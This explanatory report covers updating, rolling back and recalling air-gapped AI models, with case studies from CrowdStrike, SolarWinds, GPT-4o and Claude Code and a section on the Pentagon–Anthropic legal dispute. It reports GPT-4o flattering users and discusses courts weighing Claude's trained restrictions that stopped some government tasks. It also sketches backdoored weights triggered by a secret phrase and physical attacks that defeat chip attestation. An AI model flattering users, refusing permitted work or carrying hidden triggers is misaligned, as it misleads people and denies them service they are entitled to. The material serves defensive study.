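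These designs protect a customer who wants updates against anyone trying to withhold them, but they don't show the developer whether the customer has installed anything. Uptane handles this for cars with a signed version report from each computer, listing the software it is running and the latest time it can verify. The manufacturer compares the reports with its records to work out what the car needs. An isolated site could produce the same kind of report for each of its machines, but someone would have to carry the reports out and send them.

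## What goes wrong when an update is installed?

An update can do more harm than the flaw it fixes, and on an air-gapped machine only someone in the building can undo the update. Makers of door locks, pacemakers, cars and security software have all faced a version of this problem. Most of their failures were obvious because something stopped working. A bad update to an AI model may leave it running but giving worse answers, which is harder to notice.

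### Updates that disabled the machine

In August 2017 LockState, an American maker of internet-connected door locks, sent its 6000i locks firmware (built-in software) meant for another model, the 7000i. CE Pro's *Failed Firmware Update Takes Down 500 LockState Smart Locks* (2017) reported that the mistake affected more than 500 customers. The locks could no longer receive updates, so LockState couldn't send them the right firmware. About 200 of these customers were Airbnb hosts, whose guests open the door with a code. Physical keys still worked, as the International Business Times noted, but hosts had to get one to each guest. According to Trusted Reviews, some customers had to remove the lock and send it back for a reset.

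A similar mismatch caused a far bigger failure on 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. New versions of the program went first to CrowdStrike's own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike also sent out small data files describing new methods of attack, but without a staged release. According to TechRadar's *Perfect storm*, a CrowdStrike executive told Congress that the company sent out 10 to 12 of these a day.

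CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of those files caused the crash. The file format had 21 fields, but the program supplied values for only 20. Nobody noticed for months, because every test and every earlier file had a wildcard in the last field, which matches anything. The new file required a specific value there, so the program tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its list and crashed Windows. The file had passed CrowdStrike's checking tool because that tool was also built for 21 values.

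CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had reached about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Many crashed again each time they started, before they could download the correction. Microsoft published a repair tool that staff had to carry to each machine on a USB drive, and some machines also needed a recovery key for their encrypted disks. Airlines cancelled 3,000 flights and hospitals cancelled operations, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps*. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of machines were online.

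CrowdStrike's data files are much like the small, frequent filter updates that could protect an isolated AI model from new jailbreaks. An isolated site can still use such updates, but it should load each one on a spare machine first. It also has to decide in advance whether the model keeps answering if a filter crashes. An AI research assistant can stop until somebody fixes the filter. Operators who rely on a model in an emergency might prefer it to continue without the filter, with a person checking its answers.

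### Updates that need someone on the spot

Installing a sound update also carries some risk. In 2017 Abbott released new firmware for pacemakers whose flaw could let an attacker send them commands by radio. The Washington Times (2017) reported the FDA's warning that an attacker could drain the battery or change how the device paced the heart. About 465,000 people in the United States had one of these pacemakers. A doctor had to install the update in person by holding a wand over the implant, which took about three minutes.

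The FDA knew of no patient whom the flaw had harmed. It also published failure rates from Abbott's earlier firmware updates. In 0.161% of cases the update didn't finish and the device went back to its old firmware, in 0.023% the device lost its settings, and in 0.003% it stopped working altogether. If all 465,000 patients had the update and these rates held, about 750 pacemakers would go back to the old firmware, 107 would lose their settings and 14 would stop working. The FDA therefore recommended that doctors discuss the risks and benefits with each patient at the next regular visit (American Hospital Association, 2017), instead of telling everyone to have the update at once.

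An AI developer could help its isolated customers make the same kind of decision by publishing how often its past updates failed. A customer who knows that two of the last 40 updates had to be removed can weigh the risk of a failed update against the danger of the flaw.

The Jeep recall of 2015 shows how a company can deliver a fix by hand to very many machines. Researchers had taken control of a moving Jeep Cherokee through its internet-connected entertainment system. Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles, under government pressure according to *Jeep Hack* (Matthews, 2015). Owners could download the new software, take the car to a dealer, or wait for a USB drive in the post, according to the company's letter to them, *RADIO SECURITY VULNERABILITY*.

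Posting drives is cheap, but it only works if owners install the software. It also teaches people to trust drives that arrive in the post, so the car has to check the software's signature. By 23 July, Fiat Chrysler had also added protection in the mobile phone network that blocked access to many of the car's systems, according to Autoblog (2015). This worked at once and didn't require owners to do anything. An air gap similarly gives an isolated site time to install a fix carefully.

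### A valid signature on a malicious update

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that large organisations use to manage their networks. Attackers whom the US government later identified as Russian foreign intelligence got into the system that builds Orion from its source code. They inserted their malware during the build, so SolarWinds signed the infected updates and sent them to customers from March 2020. About 18,000 customers installed them. The attackers then broke into about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies, according to a White House count in February 2021.

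The update had a valid signature, a new version number and the right format, so customers' machines accepted it. Testing it for a few days would probably not have exposed the malware, which could stay dormant for up to two weeks. The security firm FireEye discovered it only in December 2020, while investigating a breach of its own network. The US government then ordered its civilian agencies to disconnect or switch off the affected machines.

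The malware would have achieved little on a truly air-gapped network, because it had to contact the attackers' server for instructions. A tampered AI model needs no such contact and could behave normally until a prompt contains a secret phrase, then leave out a safety warning or write insecure code.

Software companies can make this kind of attack much harder by having two teams build the same source code on separate machines and compare the fingerprints of the results. If the build process is exactly repeatable, any difference means something has gone wrong on one of the machines. The method works for an AI model's serving software and for the step that shrinks finished weights to fewer bits, but not for training, because large training runs are too expensive to do twice and rarely give identical weights. For the weights, the customer has to rely on the developer's own security and on tests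 for hidden behaviour.

The table sets each case beside a similar fault in an air-gapped model.

| Case | Scale | What went wrong | Recovery | Similar fault in an air-gapped model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LockState locks | Over 500 customers | Firmware for a different lock | Some locks went back to the maker | Staff load an add-on made for another version of the model |
| Abbott pacemakers | 465,000 devices eligible | A small share of installations fail | Return to old firmware, or treatment at the clinic | A power cut leaves half-written weights on the disk |
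| Jeep recall | 1.4 million vehicles | The fix needed action by each owner | Download, dealer or posted USB drive | The drive arrives and nobody installs it |
| CrowdStrike | 8.5 million computers | A data file didn't match the program | Repair by hand, machine by machine | A new filter crashes the serving software |
| SolarWinds | About 18,000 customers | Malware in a signed update | Disconnection and rebuilding | The developer signs weights or software that an attacker has changed |

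### Checking the fit and keeping a way back

The LockState and CrowdStrike updates both passed checks that should have caught a mismatch. A device can prevent this if each update comes with a signed list of the hardware and software it needs, and the device refuses any update whose list doesn't match what it has. CrowdStrike now checks the number of fields when it builds the program, and the program checks it again before reading a value.

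An AI model needs a longer list. A set of weights works only with the right tokenizer, which splits text into pieces, and takes instructions in a certain format. An adapter fits only the version it was trained on. If the next version has the same dimensions, the old adapter may load without an error message but make the answers worse. The list should therefore include the fingerprint of the exact weights the adapter needs. A customer that has trained its own adapter will usually have to retrain it whenever the weights change.

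Compatibility checks don't catch every fault, so many phones and embedded devices also keep two copies of their software. An update then works like this:

1. The device writes the new version into a second storage area while the old version keeps running.
2. It checks the new version's fingerprint, allows it, say, three attempts to start, and restarts.
3. A small start-up program, which the update leaves alone, uses up one attempt and starts the new version.
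4. The new version tests itself. If it passes, it becomes the normal version. If it crashes or freezes, a timer restarts the device, and after three failures the start-up program goes back to the old version.

This could have saved the LockState locks if the self-test had included reconnecting to the company's server. CrowdStrike's software could likewise have dropped its newest data file after several crashes in a row.

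An air-gapped site can test an update by having the model answer a few hundred prompts from the site's fixed test set, since it can't use a connection to the developer as the test. Keeping the old version doesn't require twice as many chips, because only one version has to run at a time. Switching back is quick, since loading a terabyte of weights at five gigabytes a second takes a little over three minutes. The automatic return to the old version responds only to faults that the test measures, so staff should keep the old version for some weeks after a successful start and be able to switch back by hand.

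### When the old version is unsafe

Letting customers return to an earlier version conflicts with protecting against rollback attacks. A machine that rejects any version older than its newest one is safe from these attacks, but the customer then can't undo a bad update.

One solution is for the machine to store a security floor, the lowest version it may run, separately from its current version number. Suppose a site runs version 8 and installs version 9, which closes a serious security hole. The floor stays at 8 during a two-week trial, so staff can return to version 8 if version 9 causes trouble. The floor then rises to 9, and version 8 no longer starts. If staff discover a fault in version 9 in the third week, the developer has to send a version 10, which may be little more than version 8 with the hole closed.

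A longer trial gives staff more time to find faults, but it also gives an attacker inside the building more time to bring back version 8.

An AI system allows a better compromise for some flaws, because its filters and weights can have separate floors. If the hole in version 8 is a jailbreak that a filter can block, the site can go back to the old weights and keep the new filter. The filter's floor can rise at once, and the floor for the weights can rise later, when staff trust the new version. This doesn't work for a flaw that no filter can recognise, such as a tendency to misread tables.

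A floor can also make things worse if the newest version contains the attack, as with SolarWinds. A machine that has already raised its floor will then reject the last clean version, because it is older. The developer can fix this by signing a statement that lowers the floor, but the statement must be at least as hard to forge as an update, since an attacker could use one too.

### Models that get worse without crashing

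In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update did well on the standard tests and that the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but none of the tests before release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead.

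The release finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, the problem was clear from users' reactions and OpenAI's own data. That night OpenAI changed the model's instructions as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users' feedback had probably also contributed to the problem, because OpenAI had begun using their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. A site that judges an update only by whether its staff like it could make the same mistake.

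Between 4 March and 16 April 2026, Anthropic made three changes that worsened Claude Code, according to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The first made the model think less by default. The second was meant to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, but a bug deleted it again at every later step, so the model seemed forgetful. The third was an instruction to keep answers short, which had shown no problems in weeks of testing.

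Some users cancelled their subscriptions, and an executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's tests did not at first reproduce the problems users described. Anthropic undid the last of the three changes on 20 April, after a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one measure. It says that specific examples sent in by users made the fixes possible.

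Comparing fingerprints of the weights would not have revealed the problem, because the weights were not the cause. An isolated site would have had to notice that the answers had got worse, and a small decline is hard to measure. Suppose the site has 1,000 programming tasks and the old version solves 700 of them. If chance affects each task independently, two runs of the same version typically differ by about 20 tasks. A fall of three percentage points, to 670, could easily be due to chance. With 5,000 tasks, the same fall would be 150 tasks against a typical difference of about 46, which is hard to explain by chance. Few customers will have 5,000 good test tasks, but a developer can supply them with the update.

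A fault can also depend on the hardware. In August 2025 Anthropic changed how Claude chooses its next word and set off a hidden bug in the software that prepares programs for Google's AI chips. The model sometimes left out the most likely word. Whether the bug appeared depended on how many requests the chips were handling together and on other details unrelated to the prompt. Customers who used Claude through other cloud companies weren't affected, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. An isolated site with an unusual set of chips could have a fault that appears nowhere else, so it should run its tests on the machines it uses.

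Anthropic also found that its privacy rules slowed the investigation, because engineers could not freely read the conversations where the faults occurred. At an isolated site, the developer's engineers can't read any conversations unless the customer lets them.

Some changes build up over several versions. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had rewarded metaphors about such creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of all answers but two thirds of the uses of "goblin", a pattern OpenAI could see only by comparing many conversations. OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 by the time it found the cause, so it added an instruction to curb the habit. This habit was harmless, but a tendency to understate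 risks could spread in the same way. A site that compares each version only with the previous one might miss a gradual change, so it should also keep some results from its first version for comparison.

### Staged release depends on reports

In a staged release, the developer gives an update to a small group of users and watches for problems before sending it to more. CrowdStrike now releases its data files this way, first to a test group and then to successively larger groups, and pauses at each stage to collect data from the machines. If something goes wrong, it restores the earlier file. Customers can also choose to get the files later or not at all, according to Government Technology, although those who wait go longer without protection against new attacks.

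The pauses are useful only if customers report back to the developer. Suppose a developer has 100 isolated customers, each making 10,000 requests a month, and sends an update to five of them first. The update causes a serious error once in 10,000 requests, so the five sites together have about five errors in the first month. If staff recognise one error in ten, the chance that anyone notices at least one is 39% after one month and 78% after three. But if the five sites can't report what they notice, the developer knows no more after three months than on the first day, and the other 95 sites get the same faulty update.

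A lack of complaints doesn't show that an update worked, because staff at a site may have given up on the model and gone back to doing the work by hand. The developer should therefore wait for a positive report from the first group before sending out more drives. The report can be short, giving the test results from before and after the update, the number of errors users reported, and whether staff went back to the old version.

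The first group to install an update should be customers who can report back and whose hardware and work resemble those of the rest. An intelligence agency that lets no information out can install it last and benefit from what the others report. This is harder if most customers are secretive, or if each has retrained its model.

Staging also takes time. If deliveries are quarterly and the second group waits for the next one, its average exposure window grows from 95 days to about 186. A developer can avoid most of this delay by sending a courier to the second group as soon as the first group reports success. For an urgent filter, the developer may only have time for a few days of staging at two or three sites.

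### Do air gaps protect customers from bad updates?

CrowdStrike's faulty file harmed only computers that were online during the 78 minutes it was available, according to the company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). An air-gapped computer would almost certainly not have received it. More generally, an isolated customer can wait to install each new version until hosted customers have used it for a while.

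How much this helps depends on how quickly people discover a fault. Suppose that once a quarter, on a random day, a developer copies the version its hosted customers are using and delivers it to an isolated site. For each of these three faults, the table shows the chance that the copy contains a fault that lasted as long.

| Fault | How long hosted or connected customers had it | Chance that a quarterly copy contains it |
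|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's data file | 78 minutes | 0.06% |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | About 4 days | 4% |
| Claude Code's forgetfulness | 15 days | 16% |

The isolated site usually avoids the fault, but if it gets it, it keeps it until the next delivery, 91 days later. In the third case, a 16% chance of 91 faulty days comes to an average of 15, the same number the connected customers had. So copying at random doesn't reduce a site's average number of faulty days, but concentrates them in a few sites that each have the fault for a whole quarter.

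The site does better if it uses the time before installation. On the 95-day schedule, an update spends about 45 days at the site, being tested and waiting for a maintenance slot. Developers discovered all three of these faults in less time than that, so a phone call could have stopped the installation if the developer had known which version the site had received and somebody at the site had answered.

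Delaying an update doesn't protect a site from faults that hosted customers don't have or don't notice. The SolarWinds malware went undiscovered for about nine months, and a hardware fault at one site may never appear anywhere else. Once a faulty version is running, a correction takes weeks or months to reach an isolated site. If a safe earlier version is stored on the site's own disk, staff can restore it in a few minutes, as long as someone there has noticed the fault and has the authority to switch back.

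## Can an isolated model be recalled or made to expire?

A developer needs the customer's help to withdraw an air-gapped model, unless it built a time limit into the model before delivery. The developer can withdraw a hosted model on its own in an evening.

### A hosted model withdrawn within hours

At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday, 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive barring foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government had learned of the Amazon researchers' bypass. That day, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company would disable both models for every customer. Anthropic later explained that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. By 12:25 am, about seven hours after the directive arrived, Kahn's *Anthropic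 disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) had reported that both were off.

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown, with its new classifier. Sobhan (2026) adds in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI had also been asked to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

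Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass did not justify "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". A mistaken recall of a hosted model takes effect as quickly as a justified one. A disconnected copy of Fable 5 would have kept running through those 19 days, which would have helped the customer if Anthropic was right about the bypass and endangered others if it was wrong.

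### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

In the same year, the Pentagon needed more than six months to remove Claude from its systems, even though its leaders wanted the model gone. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the ban on 27 February, with a six-month deadline, after Anthropic had insisted on limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. A memo of 6 March gave staff 180 days, and a nearly identical memo of 2 April restarted that period. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) describes how these memos moved the deadline from 27 August to 2 September and then to 29 September.

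*Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) reports that the March memo told officials to start with systems for critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defence, and left room for exemptions after the deadline. The order took months to pass down to contractors. The Air Force issued its own version, less than a page long, on 21 May, and its research laboratory sent contractors a formal notice on 9 July. Contractors also had to find out where they were using Claude. Breaking Defense notes that users may not know which programs depend on it, because software companies build on each other's products.

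Replacing the model was slow too. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products then used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Scientific American explains that staff have to disconnect Claude from each system separately, and that any replacement needs security approval before it can be used on a classified network. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to drag out the removal in the hope of a settlement, Air Force Times reported.

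On 10 September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said the work on Maven, a military data system from Palantir, had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). His 90% figure was a spoken estimate, and he had publicly attacked Anthropic during the dispute. Anthropic was still fighting the ban in court, where it lost an appeal on 25 September (Federal Times, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*).

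A safety recall could be faster, because a customer can switch a dangerous model off first and look for a replacement afterwards. The developer can phone the site, and staff can stop the model within minutes. They should first call back on a known number, since an attacker could pose as the developer to shut the model down. However, few organisations will switch off a model they depend on if they have no replacement. Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake. A site that keeps a second, already approved model on its disks can obey a recall the same day.

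### Weights that only approved machines can read

If a developer can't count on the customer, it can try to keep control of the weights through the hardware. Some server processors and AI chips support confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory so that the machine's own administrators can't read it. Google uses NVIDIA's version to protect Gemini on customers' premises. In a typical design, the weights load as follows:

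1. The developer encrypts the weights and delivers the encrypted files.
2. When the server starts, its chips produce an attestation, signing fingerprints of the software they have loaded with secret keys that the manufacturer built in.
3. A key server compares the attestation with a list of approved machines and software. For a connected site, the developer can run the key server itself. Behind an air gap, it has to be a locked-down device in the customer's building.
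4. If everything matches, the key server releases the key to the weights in a form that only those chips can open.
5. The chips decrypt the weights inside their protected memory.

A stolen drive is then useless without an approved machine. The developer can also put the safety stack on the list of approved software, so that the weights won't load if someone has removed a filter. But the customer's staff can then no longer fix a broken filter themselves unless the developer leaves some settings off the list.

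Encryption alone doesn't recall a model, because the on-site key server will keep releasing the key until somebody changes its list. The server also needs regular deliveries of the manufacturers' lists of chips and firmware that are no longer trustworthy, which a connected key server would download.

### Physical attacks on the protected chips

In 2025 several university teams defeated these protections on Intel and AMD processors, using physical access to the server and home-made equipment that cost between about $50 and $1,000. One team extracted the secret keys used to sign attestation statements. With those keys, an unapproved machine could pass as an approved one. The team showed that this also undermined attestation for NVIDIA's AI chips.

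Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind. That is reasonable for a cloud data centre, where guards control access to the machines and confidential computing mainly protects customers from malicious software and administrators working remotely. At an air-gapped site, the customer controls physical access, so if it decides to keep a model that the developer has recalled, its own engineers can open the server and take as long as they need.

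Most customers probably wouldn't tamper with a leased server to keep a recalled model. A bank that did would risk a lawsuit and its supply of future models, just to keep a version that its developer considers faulty. A government that expects to lose access anyway has less to fear. To make tampering harder, a developer could store its keys in a small security module of the kind banks already use, which erases the keys if someone opens the case. But the weights must still pass through the AI chips and their memory, and it is hard to seal a whole server because technicians need to replace its parts.

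### Keys that lapse unless someone renews them

A developer can also deliver a key that works only for a limited time. To keep the model running, the site needs a new renewal code before the old one lapses. The code can be a date and a digital signature, about 110 characters in all, which staff can type in or scan from a sheet of paper. To withdraw the model, the developer stops sending codes.

How long each code lasts determines how quickly the model stops and how late a new code can arrive before a healthy model stops unnecessarily.

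| New code every | Each code lasts | Time the model runs after the last code it gets | Average time until it stops, if the developer decides on a random day | How late a code can be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 14 days | 14 days | 10.5 days | 7 days |
| 30 days | 45 days | 45 days | 30 days | 15 days |
| 90 days | 120 days | 120 days | 75 days | 30 days |

Even weekly codes take much longer to work than the evening Anthropic needed in June 2026. But they put a firm limit on how long an old version can run, which no notice or phone call can do.

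The same trade-off applies when a government stops the renewals. If Anthropic had been unable to send codes to a foreign customer during the 19 days of the June directive, a site on weekly codes would have lost its model. A site on 90-day codes would have kept its model, because even its oldest code would have had 30 days left. A site on monthly codes would have had about a 13% chance of losing its model.

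Expiry dates need a clock that the customer can't turn back. Signed dates and satellite time protect a site from outsiders, but they are weaker when the customer may want the clock to be wrong. A developer can instead license a fixed amount of use. A site that makes 10,000 requests a month could get a code for 40,000, and a hardware counter would count them down. The counter has to be in memory that staff can't restore from a backup. The code would normally last four months, and it would never run out on an idle machine. If an emergency tripled the site's use, the code would run out after 40 days, when the site needed the model most.

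### Licences for chips and proof of deletion

Some researchers want to put a similar limit on AI chips. Under offline licensing, a chip stops working or slows down unless it has a recent licence from its manufacturer or a regulator. James Petrie's 2024 design would add this to existing chips through a firmware update. He judged that NVIDIA's H100 probably had the security features the design needs. He also judged that the system would remain vulnerable to physical attacks, though these might be expensive to repeat on thousands of chips.

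These proposals are mainly meant to enforce export controls and prevent unregulated training. Offline licensing is a crude way to recall a model. A lapsed licence would stop the model, whether its weights are open or closed, but it would also stop everything else the customer runs on the chip. NVIDIA publicly rejected kill switches in its chips in August 2025, arguing that hackers and hostile states could exploit them.

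After a recall, the developer may also want proof that the customer has deleted the weights. If the customer only ever had them in encrypted form, destroying the key is enough, and a security module can sign a statement that it has done so. If the files were readable, an inspector can fill the machine's storage with random data, then ask for a fingerprint of that data combined with a new random number. A machine that still held the weights wouldn't have room for all the data, so it couldn't calculate the correct fingerprint. At five gigabytes a second, filling 30 terabytes takes 100 minutes.

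This proves only that the inspected machine holds no copy of the model. A copy could still be on a disk elsewhere, and no test can rule that out.

| Method | Clock | Physical access | Customer's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights with attestation | Not needed to load the weights | Nobody taps the memory or extracts the chips' keys | Needed for a recall, since someone must block or delete the key |
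| Keys that lapse | A clock or counter that the customer can't reset | As above | Needed to keep the model running, not to stop it |
| Offline licences for chips | A clock or counter inside the chip | Nobody alters the chip or its firmware | Needed to keep the chip running, not to stop it |
| Proof of deletion | Not needed, except to time the answers | The inspector can reach all the storage | Needed throughout |

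### When expiry stops a healthy service

Early on 6 December 2018, the British mobile operator O2 lost its data network. About 32 million people, including customers of other brands that use O2's network, had no mobile internet for most of the day, and London bus stop displays no longer showed arrival times. The network failed because a certificate, a signed digital statement with an end date, had expired in software from the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson. SoftBank in Japan lost service the same day for the same reason.

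The software had worked the day before, but every operator running the affected versions had the same end date without knowing it. Nobody had attacked the software or decided to withdraw it. O2 restored its 4G service by the next morning because engineers could reach the equipment. If a model in an isolated control room expired the same way, staff might have to wait for a courier to bring a fix.

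AI developers can avoid the worst of this by giving each site a different expiry date and displaying it where operators will see it, but some models would still stop unnecessarily. With 50 isolated customers on 90-day codes, a developer sends about 200 codes a year. If one in 100 arrives more than 30 days late, two sites a year lose a model that has nothing wrong with it. That may be acceptable for a research assistant, but in a power plant's control room, two needless stoppages a year could easily do more harm than an old version with a known fault.

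A customer also has to consider what happens if the developer goes bankrupt or refuses to renew. The two sides can agree in advance that a third party will hold the means to issue codes, although this gives thieves another target.

### Warnings, reduced functions and grace periods

Expiry can be gradual. When the batteries of Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 phone kept catching fire in 2016, the company first asked owners to return the phones. It then sent American phones an update that limited charging to 60% and showed a reminder, and in December it announced another that would prevent charging altogether. The phone company Verizon at first refused to distribute that last update, arguing that some customers had no other phone and might need to call for help during the holidays.

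A model can go through similar stages. It might show a warning during the 30 days before its code expires. On the expiry date, it could lose its riskiest functions, such as running programs or controlling equipment, but keep answering questions. After a one-month grace period, it would stop working. The developer should choose which functions to disable first based on the fault, since disabling an agent's tools does little about a model that misreads tables.

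For emergencies, the site could keep a sealed envelope containing a single-use code that lets the model run for another 14 days. Staff could open it without the developer's permission, but the log would record that they had opened it. This would make a real recall take longer. With 90-day codes, a 30-day grace period and the envelope, a customer that wants to keep a withdrawn version could run it, at least in part, for up to 164 days.

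Warnings alone are the mildest form of expiry and suit most isolated sites where a stoppage could endanger people. However, they rely on staff to act, and people often fail to act on product recalls.

### How many people respond to a recall notice

American carmakers must notify owners of a safety defect and repair it for free, but owners don't have to bring the car in. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2011 that owners had on average brought in about 65% of recalled vehicles. The rate is far lower for household goods. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission reported in 2017 that companies had corrected 6% of recalled products that were already in people's homes. They had corrected about 65% of recalled products overall, but most of those were still with manufacturers and shops.

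Samsung did much better. It had recovered more than 93% of the American phones before it announced the update that blocked charging. The earlier updates can't fully explain this, because the phones were also expensive, Samsung offered refunds, and airlines had banned the phones.

A developer with 50 isolated customers should also get a better response to a recall than a carmaker, because it knows all its customers and can phone them in a day. But the Jeep owners only had to plug in a USB drive they received in the post, while an AI customer may have to give up a tool its staff use every hour. Even a 95% response can leave much of the danger in place, since the customers who refuse may be the ones who value the ability that prompted the recall.

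### Open weights

Nobody can recall open weights. The developer can take down its own download page, publish a warning and release a better version, but it can't reach the copies that other people already have. When the company Runway removed the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the download site Hugging Face in 2024, other users soon put copies back up.

An organisation that runs open-weight models can still set its own expiry dates for them. Its security staff might require a new approval for each model every six months and delete any version that doesn't get one. This protects the organisation against forgetting about an old model, but it gives outsiders no assurance that the model will ever stop running, because the organisation can extend the date whenever it likes.

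## Who has the right to change or stop the model, and who has the duty?

In 2026 two American courts reached opposite results on whether a supplier's influence over an AI model made it a security risk to the Pentagon. The developer couldn't monitor or access the model once it was running. Safety laws in the EU and California, by contrast, hold developers responsible for monitoring, fixing or withdrawing their products, or for reporting harm, but developers can't do this at an air-gapped site unless the customer helps.

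### The Pentagon's fear of a supplier's veto

The ban that removed Claude from the Pentagon's systems followed a dispute about contract terms. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic kept its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans but gave up most of the others.

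Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI can do with data on Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave him three days to agree to drop the restrictions on Claude. If he refused, the Pentagon would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without them. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth declared it a supply chain risk.

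Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, made the security argument in a four-page memo, writing that Anthropic might try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also feared hidden back doors. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts that he was particularly alarmed when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the incident was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection.

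Describing a meeting in December 2025, Michael also said Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to either limit. That would be a poor arrangement for any customer in an emergency, because a decision could depend on whether someone at the supplier answered the phone.

Anthropic replied under oath in March that it had no back door or remote "kill switch", and that any update needed approval from both the government and the cloud provider. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April, stated that once Claude was running in a classified environment, the company could not access it or see how people used it, and had no technical means to disable or alter it. The brief added that the Pentagon could have used ordinary contract tools, such as ending a contract for convenience or having the main contractor drop Anthropic.

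### Two courts and two definitions of risk

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The law before the court in San Francisco concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. By the time Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August, the government had backed away from its claim about back doors and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, but it still argued that it couldn't trust the company. Lin ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it.

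Her order gives an unusually detailed public account of how a closed model runs on military systems. A deployed model is static, and Anthropic can change it only by training a new one to replace it. The cloud provider and the Pentagon then test the new model, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. Claude Gov includes a monitoring program that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the program can't block anything. Anthropic also has no technical way to enforce its two limits, so it depends on the customer to honor them. The government offered no evidence against this account.

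The appeals court in Washington had to apply a broader law from 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its use. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the judges asked before the hearing whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them or their updates. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting aside the fear of a real-time kill switch, because the Pentagon would still have an unpredictable model. The government's lawyer said the main issue was trust and that Anthropic might draw new red lines.

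On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the ban by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026, No. 26-1049). The court pointed out that the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. One was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had the ordinary commercial version, according to Lin's order. Katsas, who wrote for the majority, answered the argument about the kill switch with one about updates. He argued that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't rely on models that "remain trapped in amber".

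In upholding the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic, the US appeals court majority held that the law requires no bad motive. The majority warned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to a Reuters report in Defense News. It left the decision on "how best to balance the competing risks" to the president and the secretary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

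Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously" limit the law to deliberate, deceptive acts, so it doesn't reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, notes in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took "deny" to mean simply declining to allow something. Under that reading, an ordinary licence restriction could count as a supply chain risk.

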